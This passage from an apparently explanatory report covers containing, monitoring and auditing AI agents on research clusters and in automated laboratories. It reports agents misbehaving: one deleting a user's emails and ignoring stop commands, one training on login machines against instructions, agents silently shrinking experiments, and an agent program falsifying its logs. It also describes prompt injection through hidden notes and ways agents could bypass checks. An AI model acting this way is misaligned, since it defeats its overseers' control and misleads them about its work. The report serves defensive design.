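| 1 gigabit per second | 62.5 MB | 125 MB |
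| 10 gigabits per second | 625 MB | 1.25 GB |

An attack that begins just after a report can run for nearly the full second. The detection delay also doesn't include the time Slurm then takes to suspend the job. An attacker rarely gets the whole capacity of a connection, but a table of 10,000 patients at 200 bytes each is 2 MB and takes 0.16 seconds to send at the slowest rate above.

An access key can be smaller than 100 bytes, so it could leak well before the next report. Keys therefore have to be kept where the agent can't access them. If one does leak, its owner can revoke it, which is not possible with C's records.

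To protect larger datasets, the site can slow the agent's outgoing connection. At 1 MB per second, an agent can send out 500 kB in half a second but needs more than a day to copy 100 GB. Ordinary model requests are mostly text, so this limit would probably delay them only slightly.

### Holding an action until it passes a check

A monitor can close this gap for some actions by checking them before they take effect. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Argus that does this. Argus derives a list of permitted files and destinations from the user's own request, ignoring anything the agent reads later. When a process tries to send data over the network, delete an older file or change something outside its working directory, Argus holds the operation. Fixed rules decide the clear cases,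 and a small language model decides the rest.

When Argus blocks an action, it kills the process that attempted it and any child processes. The agent keeps running and can look for another way to do its task. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session. Ending the session at the first violation would be harsher, and would let an attacker ruin a week's work by planting one sentence in text the agent reads.

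Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. On average, 74.1% of attacks failed, including those that the model itself ignored. GPT-5.1 resisted only 2.7% of attacks on its own and 61.1% with Argus. False alarms ranged from none with two of the models to 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. Argus did worst when the attack resembled normal work. When instructions were hidden in files, web pages and search results, only 20% to 46.7% of attacks failed with three of the four models.

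AEGIS's perfect score is probably due largely to its much smaller test. On a cluster, Argus would lose track of jobs submitted through the scheduler, because it follows only processes that descend from the agent. It also can't connect the actions of separate agents. AEGIS can connect them, but only after the first forbidden action.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of this year's incidents, argues that containment must also hold when several runs exchange information. Agents at OpenAI exchanged information through a package repository. AEGIS's alert for shared paths would probably not have covered those messages without an extra rule.

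### Limits on time, cost, retries and jobs

A resource limit can end a bad run without anyone having to decide whether the agent is hijacked, mistaken or just persistent. DOE recommends limits on tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls, retries and external actions, in addition to the caps on jobs, cost, running time and changed files mentioned earlier.

Retry limits are particularly useful for agents stuck on an impossible task. Agents on the Harvard cluster took a median of 16.3 minutes to revise and resubmit an experiment. At that pace, an agent whose jobs start failing at midnight would reach a cap of 20 jobs at about 5 a.m. A limit of three failures with the same error would stop it before 1 a.m.

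Limits also work better when set per task than per process or per account. Each command an agent runs starts a new process, so a limit per process does little to restrict the agent's total use. A limit per account may be too broad, because a researcher can have several agents running alongside her own work. Zheng and colleagues point out that a limit low enough to contain a flood of file requests may also slow a legitimate parallel job. To set limits per task, the site has to be able to identify each task, for example by a separate account or job number.

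If the site counts node-hours only as jobs use them, an agent can queue 20 large jobs before the first one has used any. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a system, Enclawed, that counts each job's full allocation when it admits the job.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives another example of an agent breaking a written rule. The agent trained models on login machines despite instructions not to. The researchers then added a script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job.

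### Stopping an agent from outside

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting. The agent lost this instruction when its program shortened the transcript, and it began deleting her messages. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

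An agent may not obey a stop command typed into the chat, because the model processes it as more text. An external stop, such as killing the agent's process, revoking its credential or disabling its account, works without the agent's cooperation. Some systems, such as *AIR* (2026), build incident response into the agent's own loop. This may help an agent recover from small mistakes, but it depends partly on how well the agent reasons, so it can't replace an external stop.

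Killing the agent's process or revoking its token does not cancel jobs it has already submitted. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can cancel all of that account's jobs at once. If it uses the researcher's account, someone first has to separate the agent's jobs from the researcher's.

Even within a single job, a stop can miss some processes. In an early version of Enclawed, 15 simulation processes kept running after the system had killed the programs supervising them. The current version freezes the whole process tree, checks it again for new processes, and then kills every process in it.

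Enclawed also gives each process in a job a short lease to run, which the system keeps renewing. If the lease lapses, the process pauses, so it can be stopped even when nobody can reach its node. However, a network fault can also pause a simulation that is working properly. The design needs several coordinating machines, which may be more than a small research group wants to run. Metere works for the company that makes Enclawed.

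A site should also withdraw the agent's access when a task ends normally. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency warns that slow decommissioning can leave access in place and lead to unintended activity.

### The order of response

Suppose the researcher's agent runs as a Slurm job under her full account, with a profile for project A but no container. At 2:14 a.m. it reads the note hidden in A's metadata and opens one of C's files. AEGIS reports the violation within a second and suspends the job. The security team could then follow DOE's response steps in this order:

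1. **Stop.** They suspend any other jobs the agent has submitted, hold those still in the queue, and withdraw its requests for measurements.
2. **Isolate.** They block the agent's network access and close its output directory in A to other users. They also move the file with the hidden note out of reach, so that no other agent reads it.
3. **Revoke.** They cancel the agent's token and replace every key it could have read in the researcher's home directory.
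4. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the transcript, the temporary files and the agent's stored memory, and record which jobs it submitted.
5. **Report.** They notify the institution's incident office and the owner of C's data, without pasting C's records or any keys into the help ticket.

Stopping a job comes before revoking its credential because a running job may no longer need the credential to continue. It is better to suspend the job at first than to end it, since a site may delete a job's temporary files as soon as it ends. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly advises taking a snapshot of the sandbox while isolating the agent.

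Suspension also gives people time to respond. If an alert comes at 2 a.m. and nobody looks at it until 10 a.m., a suspended four-node job holds its nodes idle for almost eight hours, or about 31 node-hours. That is a modest loss if it stops a theft, but false alarms every night would waste a lot of computing time.

The team can't assume that the quick suspension kept C's data on the cluster, because the agent's program may already have sent it to the model provider. They have to check what the program sent and, if necessary, ask the provider to delete it.

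DOE's last step is to resume only after the team has reviewed the cause, the impact and the correction. In this case, the correction would be a container without C's files. DOE suggests alerts for denied actions, so the team would still find out if another hidden note sent the agent looking for those files.

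## Recording what an agent did and why

To investigate the cause of an incident, a team needs records of what the agent did before anyone stopped it. Researchers need many of the same records when nothing has gone wrong, because a colleague may ask how they got a result that an agent produced overnight.

### Provenance, audit logs, reproducibility and explanations

Suppose the agent leaves 40 of project A's images out of a fit. The provenance of the fitted values is the record of how they were produced, including which images and code were used and who or what decided to leave out the 40.

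A security audit log records who did what and when. It would show that the agent had opened project C's files even if no result used anything from them.

A result is reproducible if someone who repeats the work gets the same answer. Complete provenance does not guarantee this, because the model behind the result may no longer exist. Reproducibility also does not guarantee that the underlying data are true, because someone who repeats the work with the same false catalogue can get the same answer.

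If the researcher had dropped the images herself, she could give her colleague a fairly informative explanation. When someone asks the agent why it dropped them, it generates new text, which may be plausible without describing what caused the choice. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable. Agents can also fail to report what they did. *Beyond Execution* (2026) warns that when an experiment is hard to run, an agent may silently use a smaller dataset or fewer training steps. An agent's explanation is worth keeping as a lead, but it is not evidence of why the agent acted.

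### PROV and PROV-AGENT

PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance with three kinds of object. An entity is a thing, such as a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a job. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so the term covers both a researcher and her AI agent.

Standard relations connect data, the jobs that process it, and whoever is responsible for those jobs. If a job reads some images and writes a table, the job "used" the images, the table "was generated by" the job, and the job "was associated with" the researcher. A reader can follow these relations back from the table to everything that went into it.

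Workflow software has long recorded this kind of history, but it usually omits a language model's prompts and responses. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include them. It records each tool call and each model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a named model with its settings, and generates a response. If a tool call relied on that response, a "was informed by" relation connects the two calls. The agent's decision is recorded as an entity, like a data file, so later activities can use it. This is probably the most valuable part of the design, because it includes the agent's choices in the recorded steps between one result and the next.

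The researchers built PROV-AGENT into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A programmer adds one line above each tool's code and a wrapper around calls to the model. While the workflow runs, Flowcept captures the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses and sends them to a database.

One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. For each layer, a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of several control options, another program scores them, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one mistake can affect every later layer. When the records of these steps are connected, a user can trace a decision back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising choice, or find every later step that depended on a faulty choice. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow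 that imitated the printing process. The demonstration shows that the records can be connected, but not how often an investigator using them would find the right cause.

*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a related demonstration, in which a scientist questioned the records of a chemistry workflow on Frontier in plain English. GPT-4 correctly identified the bond in ethanol with the highest dissociation free energy. But when the scientist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, it added up the atoms of all the molecules and fragments and answered 81 instead of 9. Someone should check the query behind such an answer before a team withdraws a paper because of it.

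### Why the workflow took a path

Alnasir (2026) argues in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that when a model chooses which task a workflow runs next, the workflow has to record that choice explicitly. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why the model chose B over C. The record needs at least the model's version, the input it received, the decision rule and the resulting action. For example, if an agent repeats a fit whenever the error exceeds 5%, the record should contain that rule and the measured error, say 6.2%. Classifiers and statistical optimisers need the same kind of record, even though they have no prompts to save.

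Such a record shows the circumstances of a decision, but not what caused it inside the model. One of PROV-AGENT's example queries is meant to retrieve the reasoning behind a decision, but it returns the model's response, which is the agent's own explanation. A researcher could test whether a particular score mattered by repeating the decision several times with that score changed, provided the model is still available.

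People's reasons can be just as hard to recover. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) describes a notebook, shared by people and agents, that had no structured field for why one curve fit was accepted. The reason appeared only in the free text of one agent study. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) argues for recording who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected each experimental action, with links to the supporting evidence.

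### A record for project A

Here is a possible record of one fit in the three-project example. The details are illustrative.

| Part | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Fit the model to A's images, using the public star catalogue"; researcher, 2 March, 09:02 | Agent's program |
| Authority | Agent may read A, write to A's results and submit jobs for A until 6 March | Authorisation server |
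| Model version | Provider, exact version name, settings and date | Gateway to the model |
| Data version | A's images, version 4; star catalogue, version 2, with its source; a checksum for each | File monitor |
| Decision | Leave out 40 images with exposures under 2 seconds; links to the prompt and response | Gateway to the model |
| Tool call | Submit script S1, with random seed 7, on 4 nodes for 24 hours, charged to A | Submission tool |
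| Approval | Researcher approved S1 with exactly those settings, 10:41 | Authorisation server |
| Job | J1 ran S1 in container K1 and read both datasets | Scheduler and file monitor |
| Result | R1, a table of fitted values, with its checksum; generated by J1 | File monitor |

DOE also recommends recording software versions, tool definitions, permission rules, denied actions, errors, costs, tests and the outcome of human review.

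The record should also distinguish what the monitor observed from what the agent reported. K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant made by Brueckner and colleagues' company, labels each link between a step and a file. A link is "observed" if the application detected it, "inferred" if another step could have made the same change, and "declared" if only the model reported it.

### Which results to withdraw

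If the star catalogue turns out to be false, the researcher can follow the record forwards from it. J1 used the catalogue and generated R1, so R1 is suspect.

Suppose the agent then read R1, picked 12 images that looked unusual, and ran a second job on them with a different, genuine catalogue, producing R2. The second job never opened the false catalogue, so a record of files alone would not show that R2 depends on it. If the record also includes the agent's decision, it shows that the agent used R1, which depends on the false catalogue, to choose the images for R2. A third result with no such dependence can be kept, as long as the record is complete.

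A path shows only that a result may be affected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. R2's measurements may be sound even though a false result influenced the choice of images. The researcher should withdraw R1 and repeat it with a genuine catalogue. She should then check whether the agent's reason for picking those 12 images still holds before she decides about R2.

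File names are not enough for this, because she may regenerate R1 under the same name after fixing the error. K-Dense BYOK compares checksums and flags notebook entries that cite an older version of a file.

### Who authorised a deletion

To check whether the overnight deletion of project B's directory was allowed, the team needs a rule, such as "a person must approve each deletion in advance, naming the directory". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a similar question about emails an agent sent. Its method compares records written by different systems, which here would be the file system, the authorisation server and the agent's program.

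If the server holds the researcher's approval for deleting that directory, dated before the deletion, her account authorised it. If the agent's log shows that she clicked "yes" but the server's complete records contain no approval, the deletion broke the rule. The click does not count, because the agent's own program recorded it. If the server's log for that night is missing, the team cannot tell whether the deletion was authorised, and it would be wrong to report a violation.

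The approval in the record above covers one script with fixed settings, so it would not authorise a deletion. Even an approval that covered the deletion would not show that she understood what she was approving. If the agent has no identity of its own, the file system's record may not show whether she or the agent deleted the directory.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent's program usually writes the only record of a run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that program. They then made one program falsify its record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The hash chain protecting the record verified correctly all 28 times, but a separate log exposed every falsehood.

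The separate log records the agent's calls to the model and its actions on the computer, two points that the agent's program can't avoid. Anything in the separate log but missing from the program's record is an omission, and anything only in the program's record is an invention or a change. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and falsely flagged no clean records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of its 28 runs because of an ordinary fault.

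Careful reading often misses altered records. The model best at telling altered records from clean ones detected 49% of the altered ones, and panels of three people detected 37%.

The separate log is also incomplete, because it records whether a process reported success or failure but not everything the process printed. The tests covered only tasks of up to seven minutes. On a cluster, the log would also have to cover the compute nodes where submitted jobs run.

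K-Dense BYOK gives its agent no tool for writing to the provenance log. However, the log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent can run shell commands with the researcher's permissions, so it could presumably still change the log. It is safer to send each entry immediately to a server where the agent's account cannot edit it.

### A small hash chain

A hash is a short value computed from some data, like the checksums mentioned earlier. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that begins with a fixed value and uses SHA-256, a standard hash function. For entry i:

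hᵢ = SHA-256(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 values are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function. It starts with a hash of 7. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read 20 files | 7 × 31 + 20 = 237 | 237 |
| 2. Delete 3 files | 237 × 31 + 3 = 7,350 | 371 |
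| 3. Submit a job of 96 node-hours | 371 × 31 + 96 = 11,597 | 630 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "Delete 0 files", its hash should be 368, which does not match the stored 371. If they also change the stored hash to 368, entry 3 no longer matches.

An attacker can also recalculate the whole chain, which is then consistent but ends in 537. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 630, elsewhere would notice. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) therefore recommends regularly signing the latest hash or storing it with a separate trusted service. The interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove unnoticed, so a high-risk system might do this after every privileged action. A signature shows only which key signed the log, so if the agent's program holds that key, it can also sign a false log.

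Neither measure helps if the program never records the deletion. The chain then contains only entries 1 and 3, ends in 464, and passes verification, and a signed copy of 464 held elsewhere also matches. A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since a given time, but not that they are true or complete.

### What to keep, and for how long

Detailed logs can leak data, since an agent's transcript may contain project C's records or an access key. DOE tells teams not to log secrets or unrestricted copies of sensitive prompts, and to apply access controls, redaction and retention rules to whatever they do log.

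Deleting old text need not break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that encrypts sensitive content and puts only its hash in the chain. After the retention period, the system erases the content but keeps the row, so the chain can still be verified. However, someone could work out a short or predictable value, such as a patient number, by hashing every possible value and looking for a match with the remaining hash.

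Redaction also limits what others can check. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately omits its raw prompts and responses, so readers can verify the calculations but cannot replay the original exchanges with the model.

It makes sense to set separate retention periods for different kinds of record. A programme could keep versions, checksums, decisions and approvals for as long as anyone relies on the result, since they take up little space. It may have to delete full prompts and outputs sooner if the data's terms require it, for example when project C closes.

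Log volume is rarely a problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for a hash-chained log. At the median pace on the Harvard cluster, an agent working around the clock would add about 2.6 MB a day.

The content that log entries refer to takes up much more space than the entries themselves, particularly if the log saves the whole transcript each time the program resends it. Storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of this duplication. For large datasets, recording a checksum and a location is enough, but these are useless if somebody deletes the only copy.

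### Repeating the analysis and repeating the agent

If the researcher has script S1, the data, the container and the random seed, she can run J1 again without the agent or any other language model. Reruns of published analyses often fail, however. Brueckner and colleagues cite a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the original result.

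The software around the model makes a large difference to what gets recorded. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to K-Dense BYOK and to Anthropic's Claude Science, both running Claude Opus 4.8. K-Dense BYOK included a record of the software environment in its output files for all 20 tasks, while Claude Science included none. The company that makes K-Dense BYOK ran this test. According to Anthropic, Claude Science keeps this information inside the application, but a colleague who receives only the exported files can't use it. K-Dense BYOK's provenance log does not yet capture software versions or random seeds, and the environment records in its output were files that the agent wrote.

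Repeating the agent's work is harder. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), researchers gave an agent the same document 30 times and asked it for a research plan each time. The plans overlapped substantially, but the candidate models and analysis methods varied from run to run.

The provider may also withdraw the model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 relied on at least one version that its provider had retired or marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that was no longer available. Only 14% of model mentions named an exact version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that four of the eight hosted models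 it compared were gone a month after its measurements. It advises treating the raw outputs as the main evidence and dating every measurement.

An open-weight model remains available if the team keeps a copy of the weights, which is a good reason to use one where it is capable enough. Random sampling and hardware differences can still change its answers.

Alnasir suggests that researchers state which level of reproducibility they claim: an exact replay, the same decisions, statistically equivalent results, or a reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision. For project A, the researcher could reasonably promise a close repeat of J1 and a full record of why the agent left out 40 images. She could also give the task to several newer models. If half of them keep those images and the fitted values change, the result depends on a choice that she will have to defend in the paper herself.

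## Agents that run laboratory instruments

If an agent's analysis goes wrong, the team can usually repeat it from the saved script and data. But an agent that runs instruments can also use up the only sample, crack a detector or burn someone's hand, and restoring a snapshot won't undo any of these.

A valid command can also be dangerous because of the state of the apparatus. If a heater accepts any setting from 4 to 150 °C, a command to heat to 120 °C is valid, but it could burst a sealed vessel holding a liquid that boils at 60 °C. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

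Retrying a request is riskier when an agent runs a laboratory instrument. If a pump dispenses a liquid but its reply gets lost, an agent that sends the command again doubles the dose. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instrument request a key that exposes duplicates. It also proposes marking irreversible operations so that the system can require a higher level of approval or block automatic retries.

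Killing the agent's process may not make the apparatus safe, because a reaction can keep heating after the agent stops. The stop procedure has to bring the apparatus to a safe state, which may mean leaving the cooling on.

### Safety and security

Safety means preventing accidents, and security means preventing misuse. Nine government agencies make a similar distinction in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their guidance on AI in industrial control systems. They also warn that someone who manipulates an AI system may get past its safety measures, so a security failure can cause an accident.

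A hardware limit of 80 °C on a heater serves both safety and security, because it holds whether the agent misread a unit or followed an instruction hidden in a file to choose 200 °C. Other controls serve mainly one. A second factor at login doesn't prevent harm from a misread unit, and a pressure-relief valve doesn't stop anyone from copying the results. Safety and security can also conflict. A security team may want a login for every command, but anyone near a smoking apparatus must be able to press the emergency stop without one.

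CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber agencies, also say in the guidance that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such systems. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but one of their reasons, that models can invent plausible facts, applies equally to a laboratory.

### The Toronto study

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected an agent to a real instrument at the University of Toronto. The instrument separates the components of a sample and helps identify them by mass. People prepared a plate of 28 wells by hand. Twenty-four wells held small reactions comparing six oxidants for making a known dye, and the other four held controls. The agent chose which wells to measure, interpreted the results and decided what to measure next. Each measurement used one injection from a well.

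The agent drafted limits for the whole campaign, and a researcher approved them once. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the allowed wells. The researcher had to switch on "agent execution" separately. After that, the agent needed no approval for individual injections.

Suppose the agent asks to measure well E4. Its request passes through four checks:

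1. **Agent process.** Ordinary code around the model checks that the emergency stop is off, that the researcher has enabled execution, and that the request fits the campaign's limits.
2. **Backend.** The laboratory's record system checks that the sample exists and keeps the request within the researcher's own projects. It then creates a measurement record.
3. **Device service.** A program on the instrument's computer claims the instrument, so that no other session can use it. It also checks the list of approved methods, the queue and the instrument's state.
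4. **Submission check.** The software immediately asks for the run's status, to catch one that failed to start. The instrument's own interlocks still apply.

If a check fails, the agent receives an error message explaining why. If all four checks pass, the instrument measures E4. A background program then gives the agent the result and starts its next turn.

The campaign used 20 injections. Another 12 injections took place outside the campaign, 11 of them before the researcher approved the limits. Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. One oxidant clearly outperformed the others, and a separate analysis of the same measurements confirmed this. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product.

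The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks automatically refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet enabled execution | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent kept repeating an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
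| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

Most of these refusals usefully prevented ordinary mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how the checks would perform under attack. The agent could search the web, so it could have read hostile text. If an attacker had hijacked it, the limits would still have confined it to approved wells and an approved method, but it could have wasted injections or reported a false ranking.

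In the design Liu and colleagues describe, only the agent process checks the campaign's limits. The check is ordinary code, so a model can't get around it by persuasion, but an attacker who took over the agent process on the server might be able to skip it. It would be safer for the device service to check the limits as well.

The researchers also ran 23 simulated campaigns, in which a program returned the saved measurement for whichever well the agent chose. With a limit of eight or more injections, the agent always identified the best well. It typically measured that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With a limit of 28, it measured the wells in order and reached the best one only at injection 21. That was a single run on one plate with one model, but it suggests that a limit can change how an agent searches as well as how many injections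 it uses.

### How the injection limit changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process.

This did no harm, because the researcher was entitled to set the limit and the campaign stayed within the original 20. But the checks rely on whatever the record contains. Anyone who can edit it, including an attacker with a stolen database password, could presumably change the allowed wells or the injection volume in the same way.

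An approved limit should change only through the approval process. To enforce this, the approval service can sign the limits, and the device service can verify the signature before each injection. If someone then changes a limit from 20 to 30 in the database, the signature no longer matches and the instrument rejects the request. The agent's program must not hold the signing key.

The approval process also needs a quick way to amend plans. Scientists often have good reasons to change a plan after 20 minutes, and if approval takes a day, they will keep editing the database. An amendment screen could show the old and new values and record who approved the change and why. Until someone approves the change, the agent can continue under the old limits.

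### What Safe-SDL proposes

The Toronto checks control which requests reach the instrument, but they don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. *Safe-SDL*, published in February 2026, describes three mechanisms intended to cover physical hazards.

An operational design domain defines the conditions under which the laboratory may run without a person, such as permitted temperatures, pressures, materials and robot positions.

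A control barrier function keeps the apparatus inside those conditions as they change. Let h be the distance from a limit, so that h is positive when the apparatus is safe and zero at the limit. The controller allows h to shrink only at a rate proportional to h itself. For a vessel at temperature T with a limit of 80 °C, h = 80 − T. If u is the heating rate and the vessel has no other source of heat, the rule is

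u ≤ γ(80 − T)

where γ sets how cautious the controller is. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the vessel may heat by at most 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, by 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the agent asks for 5 °C per minute at 60 °C, the controller reduces this to 2, the closest safe value.

The guarantee depends on the controller's model of the apparatus. If the reaction adds 3 °C per minute, the controller has to offset 1 °C per minute of that heating at 60 °C to meet the same rule. If its model leaves out the reaction's heat, or it can't cool the vessel fast enough, the temperature may pass 80 °C even though the controller is working as designed.

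The remaining mechanism, which *Safe-SDL* calls CRUTD, is a sequence of steps for each physical operation. The agent *creates* a request. The system *reads* the sensors and locks the equipment, then the request *undergoes* simulation. The system *tests* the simulated path against the limits, and the laboratory *does* the operation only after this test. Sensors then confirm that the result matches the prediction.

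In one example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts a dangerous temperature rise, so the system rejects the request and the agent proposes adding the catalyst more slowly. Checking only the intended final temperature might have missed the spike.

### The evidence so far

*Safe-SDL* presents the catalyst example as a documented case but leaves results from deployments to later versions. Its main evidence is that language models often miss laboratory hazards in benchmarks. Newer benchmarks such as *LABSHIELD* (2026) also test whether agents identify hazards and refuse unsafe instructions. Poor benchmark results are a good reason for independent limits, but they don't show that these particular limits work.

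The October follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, still describes the safety gate as "proposed". They have built basic software for controlling devices but have not yet run tests on hardware or produced safety statistics. They plan to introduce faults deliberately, such as overheating and lost communications, and measure how often the system breaks a limit, how many hazardous actions it intercepts, how many normal actions it wrongly blocks, and how long it takes to reach a safe state. These measures are sensible, since a laboratory can have no accidents simply because nothing challenged its controls.

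The closest available test, in *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is of a different system, which uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into checks that run before each robot action. In simulation, unsafe events occurred 39.5% of the time when a standard model translated the rules and 23.8% of the time with the full system.

In a separate set of 70 unsafe scenarios, the system caught 41. Even with perfect translations, it would have caught only 54, because the other 16 involved hazards that its rule types could not express, such as a reaction that generates its own heat. None of these tests used real equipment or chemicals.

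### Limits the agent cannot change

Older engineering controls offer firmer protection because they don't depend on software interpreting the experiment correctly. An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds. For example, it may keep an X-ray shutter closed while the door to the experimental room is open. A safe operating range restricts a setting such as temperature or motor position. Pressing an emergency stop brings the equipment to a safe state.

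DOE tells teams to keep all three in hardware or in control-system logic that the AI system cannot change, and to make sure an operator can take manual control at any time. Teams should involve the facility's safety staff before anyone connects the agent.

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice from the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray facility. It recommends that the agent's tool enforce any physical limit that the firmware or control library doesn't. It also recommends limiting how fast an agent can send commands, rejecting commands to a busy instrument, and offering one tool for acquiring an image instead of separate tools for motors, shutters and detectors.

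Limits in a tool are weaker than limits in the firmware, because an agent with a shell on the control computer might bypass the tool, as it can bypass checks on submitted jobs. Du and colleagues would keep general device access available for set-up and diagnosis, but a research programme should probably reserve that access for people.

The emergency stop in Toronto was a software control that blocked new submissions and kept the agent from waking up, but did not interrupt an injection already in progress. That may be acceptable for a short measurement on a finished sample, but not for a heater. The researchers never tested the stop during the campaign. An untested stop may not work, so the team should try it during a harmless run before leaving the agent alone overnight.

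Teams can find many other faults by rehearsing in simulation. In Toronto, only the instrument was simulated. The agent, its tools and the submission checks stayed the same, so the simulation could reveal a runaway loop or a broken queue without using any samples. But it only replayed old measurements, so it could not reveal a leak or an unexpected reaction. Simulations may be least accurate for unfamiliar chemistry, where teams need them most. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends conservative assumptions until experiments have shown how the reaction behaves.

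### Approving a campaign or each step

The Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that produces X-rays, was stricter than Toronto. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes an agent there that needs an operator's approval for every write to the control system.

Each approach seems reasonable for its setting. A wrong setting on an accelerator could disrupt many experiments at once. In Toronto, the reactions had finished before the agent started, and its most likely mistake was a wasted injection. If the agent had needed approval for each injection, the 13 wells it submitted during the long gap would have waited for someone to return. Frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue.

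DOE warns against approving "a vague future action". Software can enforce an approval for "up to 20 injections from these 28 wells, using this method", but not one to "optimise the reaction". Campaign approval works best when the actions are similar and each is harmless, but the limits must also cover their combined effect, because twenty safe additions can still overfill one waste container.

Irreversible actions should need separate approval, even within an approved campaign. For example, the researcher with three projects could approve 12 measurements for project A together if the instrument's own service enforced the list of samples, the method and the exposure. Any measurement that might damage or use up a sample would still need her individual approval.

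### Work that somebody could misuse

Temperature limits and interlocks don't help when an experiment is safe to run but its product is dangerous. In biology and chemistry, a laboratory also has to consider who is asking for the work and what they could do with the result.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, says the risk is greatest when capable agents are combined with self-driving laboratories and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Automation helps both legitimate researchers and people who would misuse it. Someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another. The roadmap cites proposals for "know-your-customer" screening, in which the laboratory verifies its customers' identities, and for a security consortium modelled on the gene synthesis industry's self-regulation.

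A qualified person should screen the whole campaign before it starts, since steps that look ordinary separately may be worrying together. A valid login is not enough, because it doesn't establish the purpose of the work. If the objective changes, the campaign needs a new review. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical-safety agent before approval. This agent could help the reviewer find problems but should not make the final decision.

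The laboratory's software should also restrict materials. *Safe-SDL* recommends a list of permitted materials, enforced outside the model, so that a model tricked into helping still can't obtain anything else. This also prevents some accidents, such as an agent ordering the wrong reagent. However, a discovery laboratory often needs materials that aren't on the list yet, and has to wait for a person to add each one. A list of banned materials would interrupt less work, but it would miss anything its compilers had not thought of.

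These duties would have added little in Toronto, where the agent could only measure samples people had already made. They matter much more in the next step Liu and colleagues plan, in which the agent also chooses what to prepare.

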